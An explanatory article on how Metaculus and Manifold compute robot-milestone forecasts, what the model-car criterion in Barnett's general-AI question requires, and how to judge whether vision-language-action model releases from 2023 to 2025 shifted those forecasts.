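# Robot forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, and whether vision-language-action models moved them

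## Forecasting platforms and the new robot models

Forecasting platforms are websites that collect many people's estimates of whether or when something will happen and combine them into one public number. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities. Manifold lets them bet play money, and the price serves as the probability. Both sites have questions about robots, such as when a machine will assemble a model car from the printed instructions, or whether anyone will develop a dependable household robot before 2030. Since July 2023, several companies and laboratories have released a new kind of robot controller called a vision-language-action model (VLA). It is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

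If forecasters saw those releases as progress, the forecasts should reflect it. But a forecast on these sites can also move when nobody has changed their mind, or stay the same when many people have, so its interpretation depends a good deal on how each site calculates it.

### How Metaculus builds a date forecast

On a Metaculus question that asks "when", a forecaster spreads probability over a whole range of dates instead of naming one. Sliders on the question page set the shape. Each forecast, as *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes it, is a weighted mix of up to five logistic distributions, bell-shaped curves with the density

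$$g(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-\mu)/s}}{s\left(1 + e^{-(x-\mu)/s}\right)^2}$$

where μ is the centre of the curve and s sets its width. For a single curve the median is μ, and the quartiles (the dates by which the forecaster gives a 25% and a 75% chance that the event has happened) lie about 1.1 × s on either side. Someone who centres one curve on the start of 2035 and sets s to four years thus has quartiles in 2030 and 2039. A second curve is useful for a person who thinks that the event will come either soon or much later. Many questions also leave the far end of the range open, so that forecasters can put some of their probability after the last date on the axis.

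Metaculus then combines the individual forecasts into the community prediction, the figure that most people quote. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N). Forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. On a date question the site averages the cumulative curves with those weights:

$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\sqrt{n}}\,F_n(t)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\sqrt{n}}}$$

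Here F_n(t) is the chance that forecaster n gives to the event having happened by date t. The community median is the date when F reaches 50%, and the community quartiles are the dates when it reaches 25% and 75%. On yes/no questions, the site uses a weighted median of the probabilities instead.

The weights strongly favour recent forecasts, especially on questions with many forecasters. With 1,600 forecasters, the newest 54 or so hold half of the total weight, and the oldest 800 together hold less than a thousandth of one percent. With 20 forecasters, the oldest ten hold about 18%. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that roughly √N people have to predict or update before the community prediction on a question with N forecasters changes substantially, which is about 40 people for 1,600 forecasters. The community prediction on a popular question can therefore respond quickly to news, provided that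 a few dozen people predict or update.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that a forecast's weight in the community prediction depends on how many forecasts have come in since, not on its age. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* calls the aggregate "time-weighted", which is a little loose. If nobody forecasts on a question for a year, the weights don't change, and the community prediction still consists of year-old opinions. A burst of new forecasters after a widely reported event can leave most of the earlier forecasts with little weight within days, whether or not they know anything about robots.

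When forecasters disagree about a date, averaging their whole curves can also shift the community median by several years because of who has visited lately, even if nobody revises a forecast. Suppose half of the weight sits with forecasters whose curves centre on 2030 (s = 2 years) and half with forecasters whose curves centre on 2050 (s = 4 years). The combined median falls in late 2036, a date that neither group thinks especially likely. If the early group's share of the weight rises to 60%, the median drops to early 2033, and if it falls to 40%, the median jumps to about 2043. Readers can't tell from the median alone whether opinions changed or only the mix of recent visitors did. The quartiles help somewhat, since a wide gap between them is a warning that the median may lie between two groups of forecasters.

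Metaculus partly addresses the problem of stale forecasts by withdrawing any that the forecaster hasn't updated or reaffirmed for 10% of the question's lifetime. Users can change this default percentage. On a question that stays open for thirty years, the default is three years, which is long compared with the pace of robot releases. A withdrawn forecast stops counting toward the aggregate from that day on, but earlier aggregate values don't change.

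*Analysing individual contributions*, also by a Metaculus employee, recomputed the community prediction on yes/no questions with each user left out in turn. Removing one user changed the accuracy score by no more than 2% in more than 90% of cases, although on some questions with over a hundred forecasters it changed the score by 5 to 10%. The analysis also found that people who entered the current community prediction as their own could have a surprisingly large effect, probably because each such entry makes the community prediction slower to move afterwards.

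There is decent evidence that the crowd's forecast is useful. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the full crowd with groups of the 5 to 30 users who had the best records, on up to 1,033 yes/no questions, and the small groups never clearly beat the crowd. The author suspected that results might be quite different for questions with a range of answers. A question about robots decades ahead is also very different from the typical question with a known answer.

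Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records, so an older forecast attributed only to "Metaculus" may be either one. The two were almost equally accurate on questions resolved in 2021, with Brier scores (a measure of squared error in which lower is better) of 0.107 and 0.108.

### Prices as probabilities: Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

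Manifold is a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome. A YES share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share does the reverse. If a YES share costs 0.30, anyone who thinks the chance is above 30% expects to profit by buying, and the purchase raises the price. The currency is "mana", which users cannot convert into cash, according to Manifold's *FAQ*.

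Users on Manifold can trade at any time, even when nobody else wants to take the other side, because a program does so. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes this automated market maker, which holds a pool of YES and NO shares. Its rule, set out in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, is to hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the two:

$$y^{p}\,n^{1-p} = k \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{probability} = \frac{p\,n}{p\,n + (1-p)\,y}$$

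Here y and n are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool, and p is the probability that the market's creator chose at the start. Suppose a pool has 100 YES and 100 NO shares and p = 0.5, so the market stands at 50%. A user bets 50 mana on YES. The program turns the mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 150 of each. It then gives the user YES shares until the rule holds again. The user receives 83.3 YES shares, 66.7 remain in the pool, and the market moves to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 of each share, the same bet would have moved the probability only to about 52%.

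That example leaves out fees and other users' standing offers, but it shows roughly what a Manifold percentage is. A ten-point jump may reflect bets by a hundred people or, if the pool is small, by one determined bettor. Manifold's price also has no recency weighting. It stays where the last trade left it, so as time passes without a household robot, the probability falls only when somebody bets on NO.

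People have long disputed whether play money is enough to make bettors careful. Manifold's *FAQ* cites the record of play-money sports betting and internal markets at firms such as Google as evidence that it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* argues more persuasively that a play-money balance works as a reputation system, because people want the balance to show that they have been right. But in a market that closes in 2030, that reward is years away, and a bettor who holds a position until then cannot use the mana elsewhere.

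Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and their prices come from traders' offers to one another. On Polymarket, one dollar's worth of the site's currency creates one YES and one NO share, and the winning share is worth a dollar when the market resolves. Polymarket's *Prices Orderbook* explains that the displayed probability is the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If the highest bid for YES is 34 cents and the lowest asking price is 40 cents, the site shows 37%, even if no one has traded at 37 cents. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price, which could be old in a quiet market.

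Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, also offers contracts that pay a dollar or nothing, and its *How to Read Probabilities* treats their prices as probabilities. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices are informative and become more accurate as a market nears its close. It also found a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that contracts on unlikely outcomes tend to cost more than their chances warrant.

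Both findings are reasons not to rely heavily on a real-money price for a robot milestone several years away. Interest is another reason. At 4% a year, a dollar payable in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so even a trader certain of the outcome would pay no more than that unless the venue paid interest on the stake. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters stake nothing and the site scores them on the probabilities they enter.

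### What a vision-language-action model is

A VLA usually begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on a very large number of images and texts to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Such a network can already identify a red mug in a photograph and encodes some information about how people use mugs, but it can't control a robot. Developers therefore train it further on robot demonstrations, which people mostly produce by steering a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the instruction ("put the mug in the sink") and the robot's movements. The network learns to predict the recorded movements from the images and the instruction. In use, it receives the current camera image and the instruction, outputs one movement or a short sequence of them, then receives a new image and repeats the process.

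Developers have found two main ways to make a network built for words produce movements. RT-2, Google DeepMind's model of July 2023, treats movements as text. It describes each step of a robot arm with eight numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one that signals the end of the task. The model divides the range of each continuous number into 256 bins and outputs the bin numbers as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The same network can therefore continue training on web data and robot data together. However, a large network that produces tokens one after another is slow, and the bins make the movements somewhat coarse.

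π0, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in October 2024, uses a continuous generator instead. The method is flow matching. In training, the developers take a recorded run of movements A and a run of random noise ε, and blend them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The network takes the blend, the camera images and the instruction as input and learns to predict the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the real movements. In use, it starts from pure noise and follows its predicted directions in a few small steps to a run of movements that the robot can carry out. It produces the whole run at once and without bins, which suits quick, delicate work such as folding cloth.

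Most robots at work today repeat fixed motions that an engineer programmed. A factory arm, for example, depends on every part arriving in the expected place. For a long time, robots that learned their skills were specialists too. OpenAI's 2019 robot hand learned in simulation to handle a Rubik's Cube, but that training would not have helped it load a dishwasher. A new task generally required new data and new training, and often a new program around it.

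A forecaster might treat a VLA as news for several reasons. One network handles many tasks, so progress on one may carry over to others. Users can state tasks in ordinary language, which matters for any question that expects a robot to follow written instructions. Knowledge from web data may let the robot handle objects that never appeared in its demonstrations. A forecaster who has watched language models improve with more data and larger networks may also expect the same of robots, although robot data is far scarcer than text. A release alone does not establish any of this. Developers choose what they demonstrate, and forecasters have to judge how much closer a demonstration brings a robot to meeting the resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle a question.

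### The main releases, 2023 to 2025

- **July 2023:** RT-2 (Google DeepMind), the model that brought the term "vision-language-action model" into use.
- **October 2023:** Open X-Embodiment (Google DeepMind with many university laboratories), a pooled collection of demonstrations from different types of robot, with models trained on it.
- **June 2024:** OpenVLA (a group led from Stanford University), a VLA that anyone can download and adapt.
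- **October 2024:** π0 (Physical Intelligence), the first of the company's general robot models.
- **February 2025:** Helix (Figure, a maker of humanoid robots), a VLA for a humanoid's upper body.
- **March 2025:** Gemini Robotics (Google DeepMind), a VLA built on the company's Gemini 2.0 model.
- **April 2025:** π0.5 (Physical Intelligence), a successor aimed at homes that were absent from its training data.
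- **September 2025:** Gemini Robotics 1.5 (Google DeepMind), which adds a written reasoning step before the robot moves.
- **November 2025:** π\*0.6 (Physical Intelligence), which also learns from the robot's own attempts at a task.

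## What the robot questions ask

Whether a release such as π0 brought a robot milestone closer depends on how the milestone is defined, and definitions on forecasting sites vary a good deal. The best-known definition is part of a Metaculus question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities across many fields. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has been open since 23 August 2020. Most of the question has nothing to do with robots.

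### Four criteria, one system

The question is about the date when someone publicly describes a software system that meets four criteria:

- The system can pass a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges who try to expose it as a machine. One pass is enough if the test is well designed.
- It has "general robotic capabilities". With suitable hardware and human-readable instructions, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent. This is the model-assembly criterion.
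- It averages at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled from 57 academic and professional subjects.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with a single answer to each.

A single unified system has to do all of this. In Barnett's examples of unity, the system should only need to be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the model car. He wanted to exclude separate specialist programs combined just for the test.

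It isn't clear how the rule applies to current robots. A company could connect a strong language model to a separate VLA, so that one network reads the booklet and talks to the audience while the other moves the arms. A judge might accept the pair as one integrated system or reject it as the kind of combination Barnett meant to exclude. A single VLA that did everything would fit the rule better, but it would have to stay good at programming and conversation after its robot training. Developers could also train one network on only these four tasks, and it would be unified without being general in any ordinary sense.

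According to the full text in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the Metaculus question, the question can resolve in three ways, and the earliest counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that does everything on the list, the developers can make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can do it, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system's capabilities first became public, even if the judgement comes later.

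Because a credible statement is enough, the question could resolve without a public demonstration. A reputable company with a general robot might only have to say that its system can build the model car. Forecasters who take this possibility seriously should expect a somewhat earlier date than those waiting for a video.

### The wording has changed

The question opened in August 2020, yet it specifies a "circa-2021" kit. Barnett might have been looking ahead, but other parts of the text also postdate the opening. Hendrycks and colleagues published the exam in September 2020 and APPS in May 2021, so the four criteria can't have reached their present form before May 2021. The model-assembly criterion was in place by spring 2022, when forecasters were quoting it in online discussions.

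Much later, the Metaculus question was edited again to remove the minimum score for each exam subject. In early 2025, it still required at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average, as the Manifold copy does. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, has only the average. Its link to the kit leads to a copy of the manufacturer's assembly guides page archived on 9 January 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from 15 March 2026, has the same wording.

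The later edit made the exam slightly easier but didn't change what the robot had to do, so it can't explain any change in forecasters' views about robots. The earlier revision is a bigger problem because people who forecast in 2020 or early 2021 may have been answering a question with different tests, and their forecasts are not strictly comparable with later ones.

### What building the car involves

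The Ferrari 312 T4 was a 1979 Formula One car. DeAgostini, a publisher that sells models in instalments, and its sister brand Centauria produced a 1:8 scale kit of it, a little over half a metre long. Spiro (2021), a collector who had just bought a complete set, reported in *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4* that the kit has plastic and metal parts, needs some glue and offers a choice of races to model the car on.

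A person who builds such a model has to match a picture in the booklet to one part among many similar ones, turn the part the right way round and fit it with the right amount of force. They then have to keep it in place while a screw goes in or the glue sets, and turn over half-finished sections without breaking them. None of these actions is very hard for a patient adult, but the combination is awkward for a robot. Cameras give only indirect evidence that a screw is tight or that a part has clicked into place. Parts fitted an hour ago may now be hidden inside the engine, and a VLA that works only from the current image has no record of them. A robot would therefore also need some form of memory and a plan for the whole job.

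The length of the job is a difficulty in itself. Suppose that the kit takes *n* steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and it notices and repairs a failed step with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$P(\text{finish}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^{n}$$

In a task of 500 steps, a round number chosen for illustration, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake finishes less than 1% of the time. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it finishes about 61% of the time, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. A short video of a robot placing one part neatly is weak evidence of either a low error rate or an ability to recover from errors.

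### The model-assembly criterion, phrase by phrase

Barnett allows "the equivalent of" the Ferrari kit without explaining what makes two kits equivalent. Another large model car with screws, glue and hundreds of small parts would surely count. A big LEGO car might have just as many pieces, but they snap together and tolerate small positioning errors, so a strict judge could refuse it. Flat-pack furniture would be even harder to defend as equivalent. The issue could well come up, since the archived link suggests that the manufacturer's original page has moved or been taken down, and a laboratory may struggle to buy the exact kit.

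The "appropriate actuators" are the motors, arms and hands that carry out the movements. Developers may choose whatever hardware suits the task, which puts the emphasis on the software. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Donald Hobson listed ways in which criteria like these could miss their purpose. The AI might know exactly what to do while the best available hand is too crude to do it. Or excellent hardware might let a fairly unintelligent program succeed by scanning every part in three dimensions, searching for arrangements that fit together and falling back on a programmer's list of patterns common in car models. The phrase "general robotic capabilities" gives a judge some grounds to reject that program, although the text doesn't include a separate test of generality.

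Developers must supply "human-readable instructions", which presumably means a booklet and excludes a list of coordinates or a purpose-written program. But the question sets no limit on what the system may have learned beforehand. A laboratory could record several hundred remote-controlled assemblies of the same kit, train a VLA on them and then give it a booklet that it no longer needs. This is probably the most important gap in the wording for VLAs, because they learn from demonstrations, and following an unfamiliar booklet would be much harder than repeating a practised routine. The weak-AI question, Metaculus' companion question with no robot requirement, does restrict preparation for its mathematics test by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.

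"Autonomously" clearly excludes a person steering the arms. It's less clear whether it excludes a person who opens the bags of parts, puts a dropped screw back on the table or restarts the robot after it stops. "Satisfactorily" leaves the judge to decide whether the result is good enough. There is no time limit, so a robot that takes three weeks to assemble the car could qualify.

A single demonstration "or a sufficiently similar demonstration" is enough, and the text doesn't limit the number of failed attempts. A robot that completes the kit only one time in twenty has a 90% chance of at least one success in 45 attempts, and its developers could film that one. This is much easier than performing reliably, so it brings the date forward, perhaps by years. However, a laboratory has to want to do it. Hobson pointed out that a model-building test has no commercial value, so a capable robot might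 exist for some time before anyone tested it on the Ferrari kit.

### A date that depends on the slowest criterion

Because one system must meet every criterion, the general-AI question can't resolve before the last of them falls. Let T be the date for the whole question, and let T_M, T_C, T_E and T_P be the dates when any system first meets the model-assembly, conversation, exam and programming criteria. Then

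$$T \ge \max(T_M, T_C, T_E, T_P)$$

and therefore, for every date *t*,

$$P(T \le t) \le P(T_M \le t)$$

The first line is an inequality because different systems may meet different criteria before any single system meets them all. The second line means that someone who gives the general-AI question a 50% chance by 2033 must give the model-assembly criterion at least a 50% chance by then. A coherent forecaster's median date for the robot criterion is therefore never later than their median for the whole question.

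The rule applies to each forecaster, and it also holds for the community prediction if the same people forecast both dates with the same weights. It needn't hold between two separate questions. A question about the kit alone might attract more sceptical forecasters and show a later date than the general-AI question, even though no forecaster contradicted themselves.

To see how a robot release should affect the whole, it helps to split the probability in two:

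$$P(T \le t) = P(T_M \le t)\times P(T \le t \mid T_M \le t)$$

The last factor is the chance that one system meets everything by *t*, given that some system has met the robot part by then. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give the model-assembly criterion 0.60 by a certain date and the last factor 0.83. The product is 0.50, so that date is her median. If she sees an impressive new VLA and raises only the 0.60, to 0.70, the product rises to 0.58. If her forecast is a single logistic curve with a width of s = 4 years and the whole curve moves, her median becomes about 1.3 years earlier.

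Another hypothetical forecaster has the same median, but he multiplies a 0.95 probability that the robot is good enough by a 0.53 probability that the remaining criteria are met. Even if the new VLA made him certain about the robot, his total would rise only to 0.53, which would move his median about five months earlier on the same curve. The same release should move the first forecaster's median about three times as far, although the two forecasts look identical on Metaculus.

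The second factor can also change. If the first forecaster's extra ten points come mostly from specialised robot systems that have little in common with a chatbot, a kit-building robot would be a weaker sign that a unified system is near, and she might cut 0.83 to 0.75. Her total would then be about 0.53 instead of 0.58, removing most of the effect of the release.

### Whether robotics is the bottleneck

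There was a good case in early 2025 that robotics was the limiting factor. GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the exam, just below the required average. Developers had published few recent results on APPS, where GPT-4 had reached only 22%, but scores on other programming tests were rising very quickly. Robots were improving more slowly. On that view, the general-AI question depends in practice on the model car, so VLAs should matter a great deal to it.

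The case isn't conclusive. If more than a tenth of the relevant APPS problems contain faulty tests, no system can reach 90% on them. The Turing test could also cause a delay, because companies train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a judge could expose one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Somebody would have to build a version that behaves like a person under such questioning, and then organise the test. A credible statement from a developer could avoid some of these problems, but it might not convince anyone while the old benchmarks have no recent scores.

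People also disagree about whether assembling a model car belongs in a definition of AGI. Some object that it makes the definition too strict. A system could do most remote office work or contribute to research, and so change the world considerably, while the question stayed open because the system lacked manual skill. The usual reply is that human intelligence includes manual skill, and that a definition may reasonably cover it. Others object that the four criteria are too easy, because all the tasks are short compared with a real job and none requires new scientific ideas or months of independent work.

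Both complaints can be right, since the model-assembly criterion is demanding in one area and the list as a whole omits other areas. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves "no" if its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76% in April 2026 with only seven traders, so the figure reflects those traders' views more than informed opinion.

### Whether forecasters use the criteria

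The bound and the worked examples above assume that people forecast the written conditions. Many readers of Metaculus suspect that forecasters instead see the words "general AI" and enter a date for their own idea of AGI, which may not include a robot. Others reply that Metaculus users know a question's terms can differ from its title, since their scores depend on the terms. But the score is a weak incentive to read closely when a question may stay open for decades.

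There is a little direct evidence that some forecasters read the criteria. In the discussion below Jotto999's post, the forecaster David Johnston explained that he had doubted anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system, even once it was possible. His remarks seem to concern the weak-AI question, which includes a video game. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Johnston then moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because, he said, the criteria required exactly this combination. He also said he deferred somewhat to the community, so his forecast partly reflected other people's.

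His reasoning bears on VLAs. A VLA release can matter to the general-AI question even if the robot in the video is clumsy, because it shows that large laboratories now want language and movement in the same network. Someone whose main doubt was the unity rule could reasonably change their forecast after RT-2 without thinking robots were any closer to assembling the model Ferrari.

A 2022 forecasting tournament asked a similar question without a robot requirement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI timelines with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reproduces its question on "advanced AI". The question includes the Turing test, the broad exam and the APPS problems, but replaces the robot item with the video game Montezuma's Revenge,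 which the system must learn in no more than 100 hours of play. Some summaries wrongly say the tournament used the Metaculus definition, which does include a robot item.

Learning an old video game is very probably easier than assembling the kit, so the same forecasters should give the tournament's version an earlier date. But the median was 2060 among the tournament's superforecasters and 2046 among its experts, compared with 2040 for the general-AI question on Metaculus when the tournament closed. Differences between the groups evidently outweighed the difference in wording, so comparing their forecasts can't show how much the model-assembly criterion mattered or whether Metaculus users ignored the robot requirement.

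### The other robot questions

Questions about robots alone avoid the joint-condition problem. They differ mostly in the standard a robot has to meet, as the table shows.

| Question | What the robot has to do | What sets the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Model-assembly criterion (part of the general-AI question) | Build the Ferrari kit or an equivalent from human-readable instructions | One demonstration |
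| LEGO parity | Build with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | Comparison with a young child |
| Diaper changing | Change a diaper | Success at one delicate task |
| Household robot (Metaculus and Manifold) | Handle household chores in general | Reliability; the Manifold market also has a deadline of 1 January 2030 |
| Low-cost learning robot | Learn tasks from video | A price under $20,000, so a product as well as a skill |
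| Dishes clause in Barnett's bet | Wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet | Reliability, no breakages and less than 120% of the average human time |

The last row comes from a public bet that Barnett helped offer against short timelines, the view that AGI is only a few years away. The clause was one of several conditions, with deadlines in 2026 and 2030. Another question is about Tesla's humanoid robot, and its answer depends on Tesla's plans and commercial decisions as well as on the state of robotics.

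A single video could provide much of the evidence needed to settle the model-assembly criterion, but it would hardly affect the household questions, which require performance day after day. A robot that handles each dish safely 99.5% of the time would get through about four in five 40-dish loads without an accident, which would look excellent in a demonstration. Its chance of getting through a month of daily loads without an accident would be about one in 400.

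A question with a price limit also depends on factors that have little to do with the controller, such as the cost of motors and hands and the number of robots a factory can make. A better VLA might eventually allow cheaper hardware, because a good controller can make up for an imprecise arm, but prices would fall only after a delay.

Small additions to a question's wording can also matter more than the choice of chore. Replying to Barnett's offer, one person who works with robots expected a robot to manage the dishes by 2030 if it could take its time and its developers knew the kitchen equipment in advance. He thought even 2030 was too early with the speed requirement.

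## How to tell whether a release moved a forecast

Suppose a question's median stands at 2035 before a company releases a new robot model and at 2033 a few weeks later. The release may have caused the change. So may other news, a different mix of visitors or an edit to the question. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose a window around the release, ideally before looking at the forecasts, because almost any forecast moves in some window.
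2. Take the last reading before the release and the first one after it. A reading is the forecast on a copy of the question page, together with the copy's date.
3. Subtract the drift from passing time, the change a forecast should show merely because time has passed and the event hasn't happened.
4. Compare the remainder with the question's ordinary swings over periods of the same length.
5. List the other news in the window, such as a new language model, to which forecasters may have been reacting instead.

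A short window around a release limits unrelated news and drift, but a popular question hardly moves until a few dozen forecasters have returned to it. That might take days after a famous release and months after an obscure one. In practice, the length of the window often depends on which copies of the forecast survive. For example, Helix, Gemini Robotics and π0.5 all came out between February and April 2025, so readings from December 2024 and autumn 2025 can't separate their effects.

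### Drift from passing time

Take a question with a deadline D. Let F(t) be the chance that a forecaster originally gave to the event happening by date t. If t arrives and nothing has happened, she can rule out every outcome before t. That leaves 1 − F(t) of her probability, of which F(D) − F(t) lies before the deadline. Her new forecast should therefore be

$$P(\text{before } D \mid \text{not by } t) = \frac{F(D) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

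Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening within five years, and thinks it is equally likely to happen in each year if it hasn't happened already. The chance each year is then about 16.7%, because the chance of it not happening in five years is 0.833⁵, or about 0.4. Her forecast should fall to about 52% after one uneventful year, then to 42%, 31% and 17% after the following years. The yearly drop grows as the deadline approaches. This matters for the household-robot market, which has a deadline of 1 January 2030.

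The forecaster hasn't become more pessimistic by dropping from 60% to 52% after an uneventful year. At the outset, she saw a 17% chance that her forecast would be at 100% after a year and an 83% chance that it would be at 52%, an average of 60%. If she had stayed at 60%, she would have become more optimistic about the remaining four years.

The drift is smaller if the yearly chance rises, as it plausibly does for a technology that keeps improving. Suppose she gives the five years chances of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 31%, each assuming the event hasn't happened yet. The total is still 60%, but after a first year without the event her forecast falls only to 58%, because she had expected little from that year. If she had put 30% on the first year and kept the same total, her forecast would fall to 43%.

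A date question has no deadline, so the drift appears in the median. The new median is the date x by which half of the remaining probability has been used up:

$$\frac{F(x) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)} = \frac{1}{2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad F(x) = \frac{1 + F(t)}{2}$$

Each year that passes without the event moves a forecast's median date later, by exactly one year if the yearly chance is constant and by less if it is rising. For a forecaster with a single logistic curve centred on the start of 2035 and a width of s = 4 years, a 2026 without the event should move the median later by only about two months.

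The general-AI question seems to go the other way. In a copy from August 2025, Metaculus gave a median of July 2032, with quartiles of 28 November 2027 and December 2041. If the forecast put no probability before mid-August 2025, those dates imply a yearly chance of about 12% until the lower quartile, 8% from there to the median and 7% from the median to the upper quartile. Because the chance is highest in the early years, an uneventful first year delays the median more, by about 1.7 years under the formula.

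But the formula was derived for one person, and a community prediction combines many people's forecasts. In the earlier example, the crowd was split evenly between people centred on 2030 and on 2050, with a combined median in late 2036. If one person held that combined curve and the event hadn't happened by the start of 2028, the formula would move the median to late 2042. If instead everyone updated their own curve and the weights stayed the same, the median would move only to spring 2037. The formula gives less weight to people who expected an early date, whereas Metaculus weights people by how recently they forecast, regardless of whether events have begun to prove them wrong.

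So 1.7 years is closer to an upper limit on the drift than to an estimate of it, and if nobody updates, the drift is zero. It makes sense to subtract a range, from zero up to the formula's value. A median that moves later by an amount within that range needs no further explanation, but one that moves earlier does, since passing time can only push the forecast on a date question later.

### Forecasts that nobody has updated

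The range can leave a lot of uncertainty, as in two small Metaculus questions on LEGO parity and on a diaper-changing robot for sale to the public.

| Question | Copy | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO parity | 31 December 2024 | 214 | 15 June 2024 | 18 September 2026 | 24 March 2030 |
| LEGO parity | Autumn 2025 | 219 | 28 April 2025 | 30 March 2027 | 7 January 2030 |
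| Diaper changing | December 2024 | 17 | 13 May 2033 | 11 June 2040 | 5 December 2060 |
| Diaper changing | Autumn 2025 | 18 | – | July 2041 | – |

On both dates, the lower quartile of the community prediction for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was in the past. This implied a more than 25% chance that the event had already happened, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may have thought a laboratory had quietly met the conditions, but most of that probability more likely came from forecasts that had not been updated.

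Interpolating between the quartiles puts about 31% of the December 2024 curve's probability before the date of the copy. Given that the event hadn't happened by then, the median would be where the curve reaches about 65%, in the second half of 2028, some two years after the date on the page.

The LEGO median then moved six months later, to March 2027, by autumn 2025, during a period that included Helix, Gemini Robotics and π0.5. Passing time alone can move a median later. Someone who held the December 2024 curve and updated it only for the passing of time would have had a median in 2029 by autumn 2025, and March 2027 is about two years more optimistic than that. Whether the crowd became more or less optimistic depends on how many people had updated, so the LEGO question is poor evidence about VLAs in either direction. The upper quartile moved about eleven weeks earlier, which passing time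 can't explain, but that is a small change.

The forecaster counts don't settle the matter. According to a description of the Metaculus API, the count on a question is the number of unique forecasters, so an increase of five shows that five new people forecast, but not how many of the other 214 returned. Old forecasts may also have expired. Metaculus announced changes to automatic withdrawal in its *News* section on 18 June 2025, between the dates of the two copies.

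Metaculus' diaper question, *When will there be a robot available for sale*, had a median of June 2040 in December 2024, with a 5% chance of a date after 2100. By autumn 2025 the median was July 2041, thirteen months later. The earlier quartiles imply a yearly chance of about 3.4% until 2033 and nearly the same after 2040. With those rates, the formula gives a drift of about ten months over the ten months or so between the copies, leaving about three months of the change that drift doesn't account for.

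One newcomer could easily account for those three months. With 18 forecasters, the newest has about 14% of the weight, and a newcomer who gave the event no chance before the mid-2040s would have moved the median at least five years later. The forecast shows no sign that the spring releases brought the diaper robot closer, but with so few forecasters, it might show none even if most roboticists had changed their minds. The question runs from 9 June 2024 to the end of 2099, so by default Metaculus would withdraw a forecast after about seven and a half years.

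Manifold has a form of the same problem, because its prices change only when someone bets. In copies from both April and December 2025, Manifold's market mirroring the general-AI question had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036.04. By April 2026 Manifold still listed 23 traders, with an expected year of 2036.38. Because the date was the same in both 2025 copies, the implied wait fell from 10.7 years in April to 10.1 in December, although probably nobody had decided that AGI was closer. The expected year is also a mean, so a few bets on very late dates push it back further than they would push a median.

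### How much the forecast moves anyway

The change that remains after subtracting drift must still be larger than the question's usual movement. The general-AI question moves a good deal even with more than 1,700 forecasters. One copy of its forecast on Metaculus, from October 2025, has a median of October 2033. Another, from around 30 October, has a median of June 2033 and appears on the page of the weak-AI question, which the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) wrote. The medians differ by four months, although none of the main VLA releases took place that month. A four-month change after a release is therefore very weak evidence that the release moved the forecast.

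A full daily history would allow a better test, which is to compare the change in the median during the release window with the changes in other windows of the same length that contain no release. If six out of forty of those windows had a change at least as large, the change in the release window isn't unusual. VLA releases have come every few months since 2023, so there aren't many windows without one, and those before RT-2 include large movements that language models may have caused.

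Another useful check is to compare the general-AI question with the weak-AI question, which has no robot requirement and probably draws many of the same forecasters. A robot release should hardly affect the weak-AI forecast, so if both forecasts move earlier by a similar amount after one, progress on robots is an unlikely explanation. If only the general-AI forecast moves, the release is a more likely cause, though a few dozen visitors arriving by chance could produce the same pattern.

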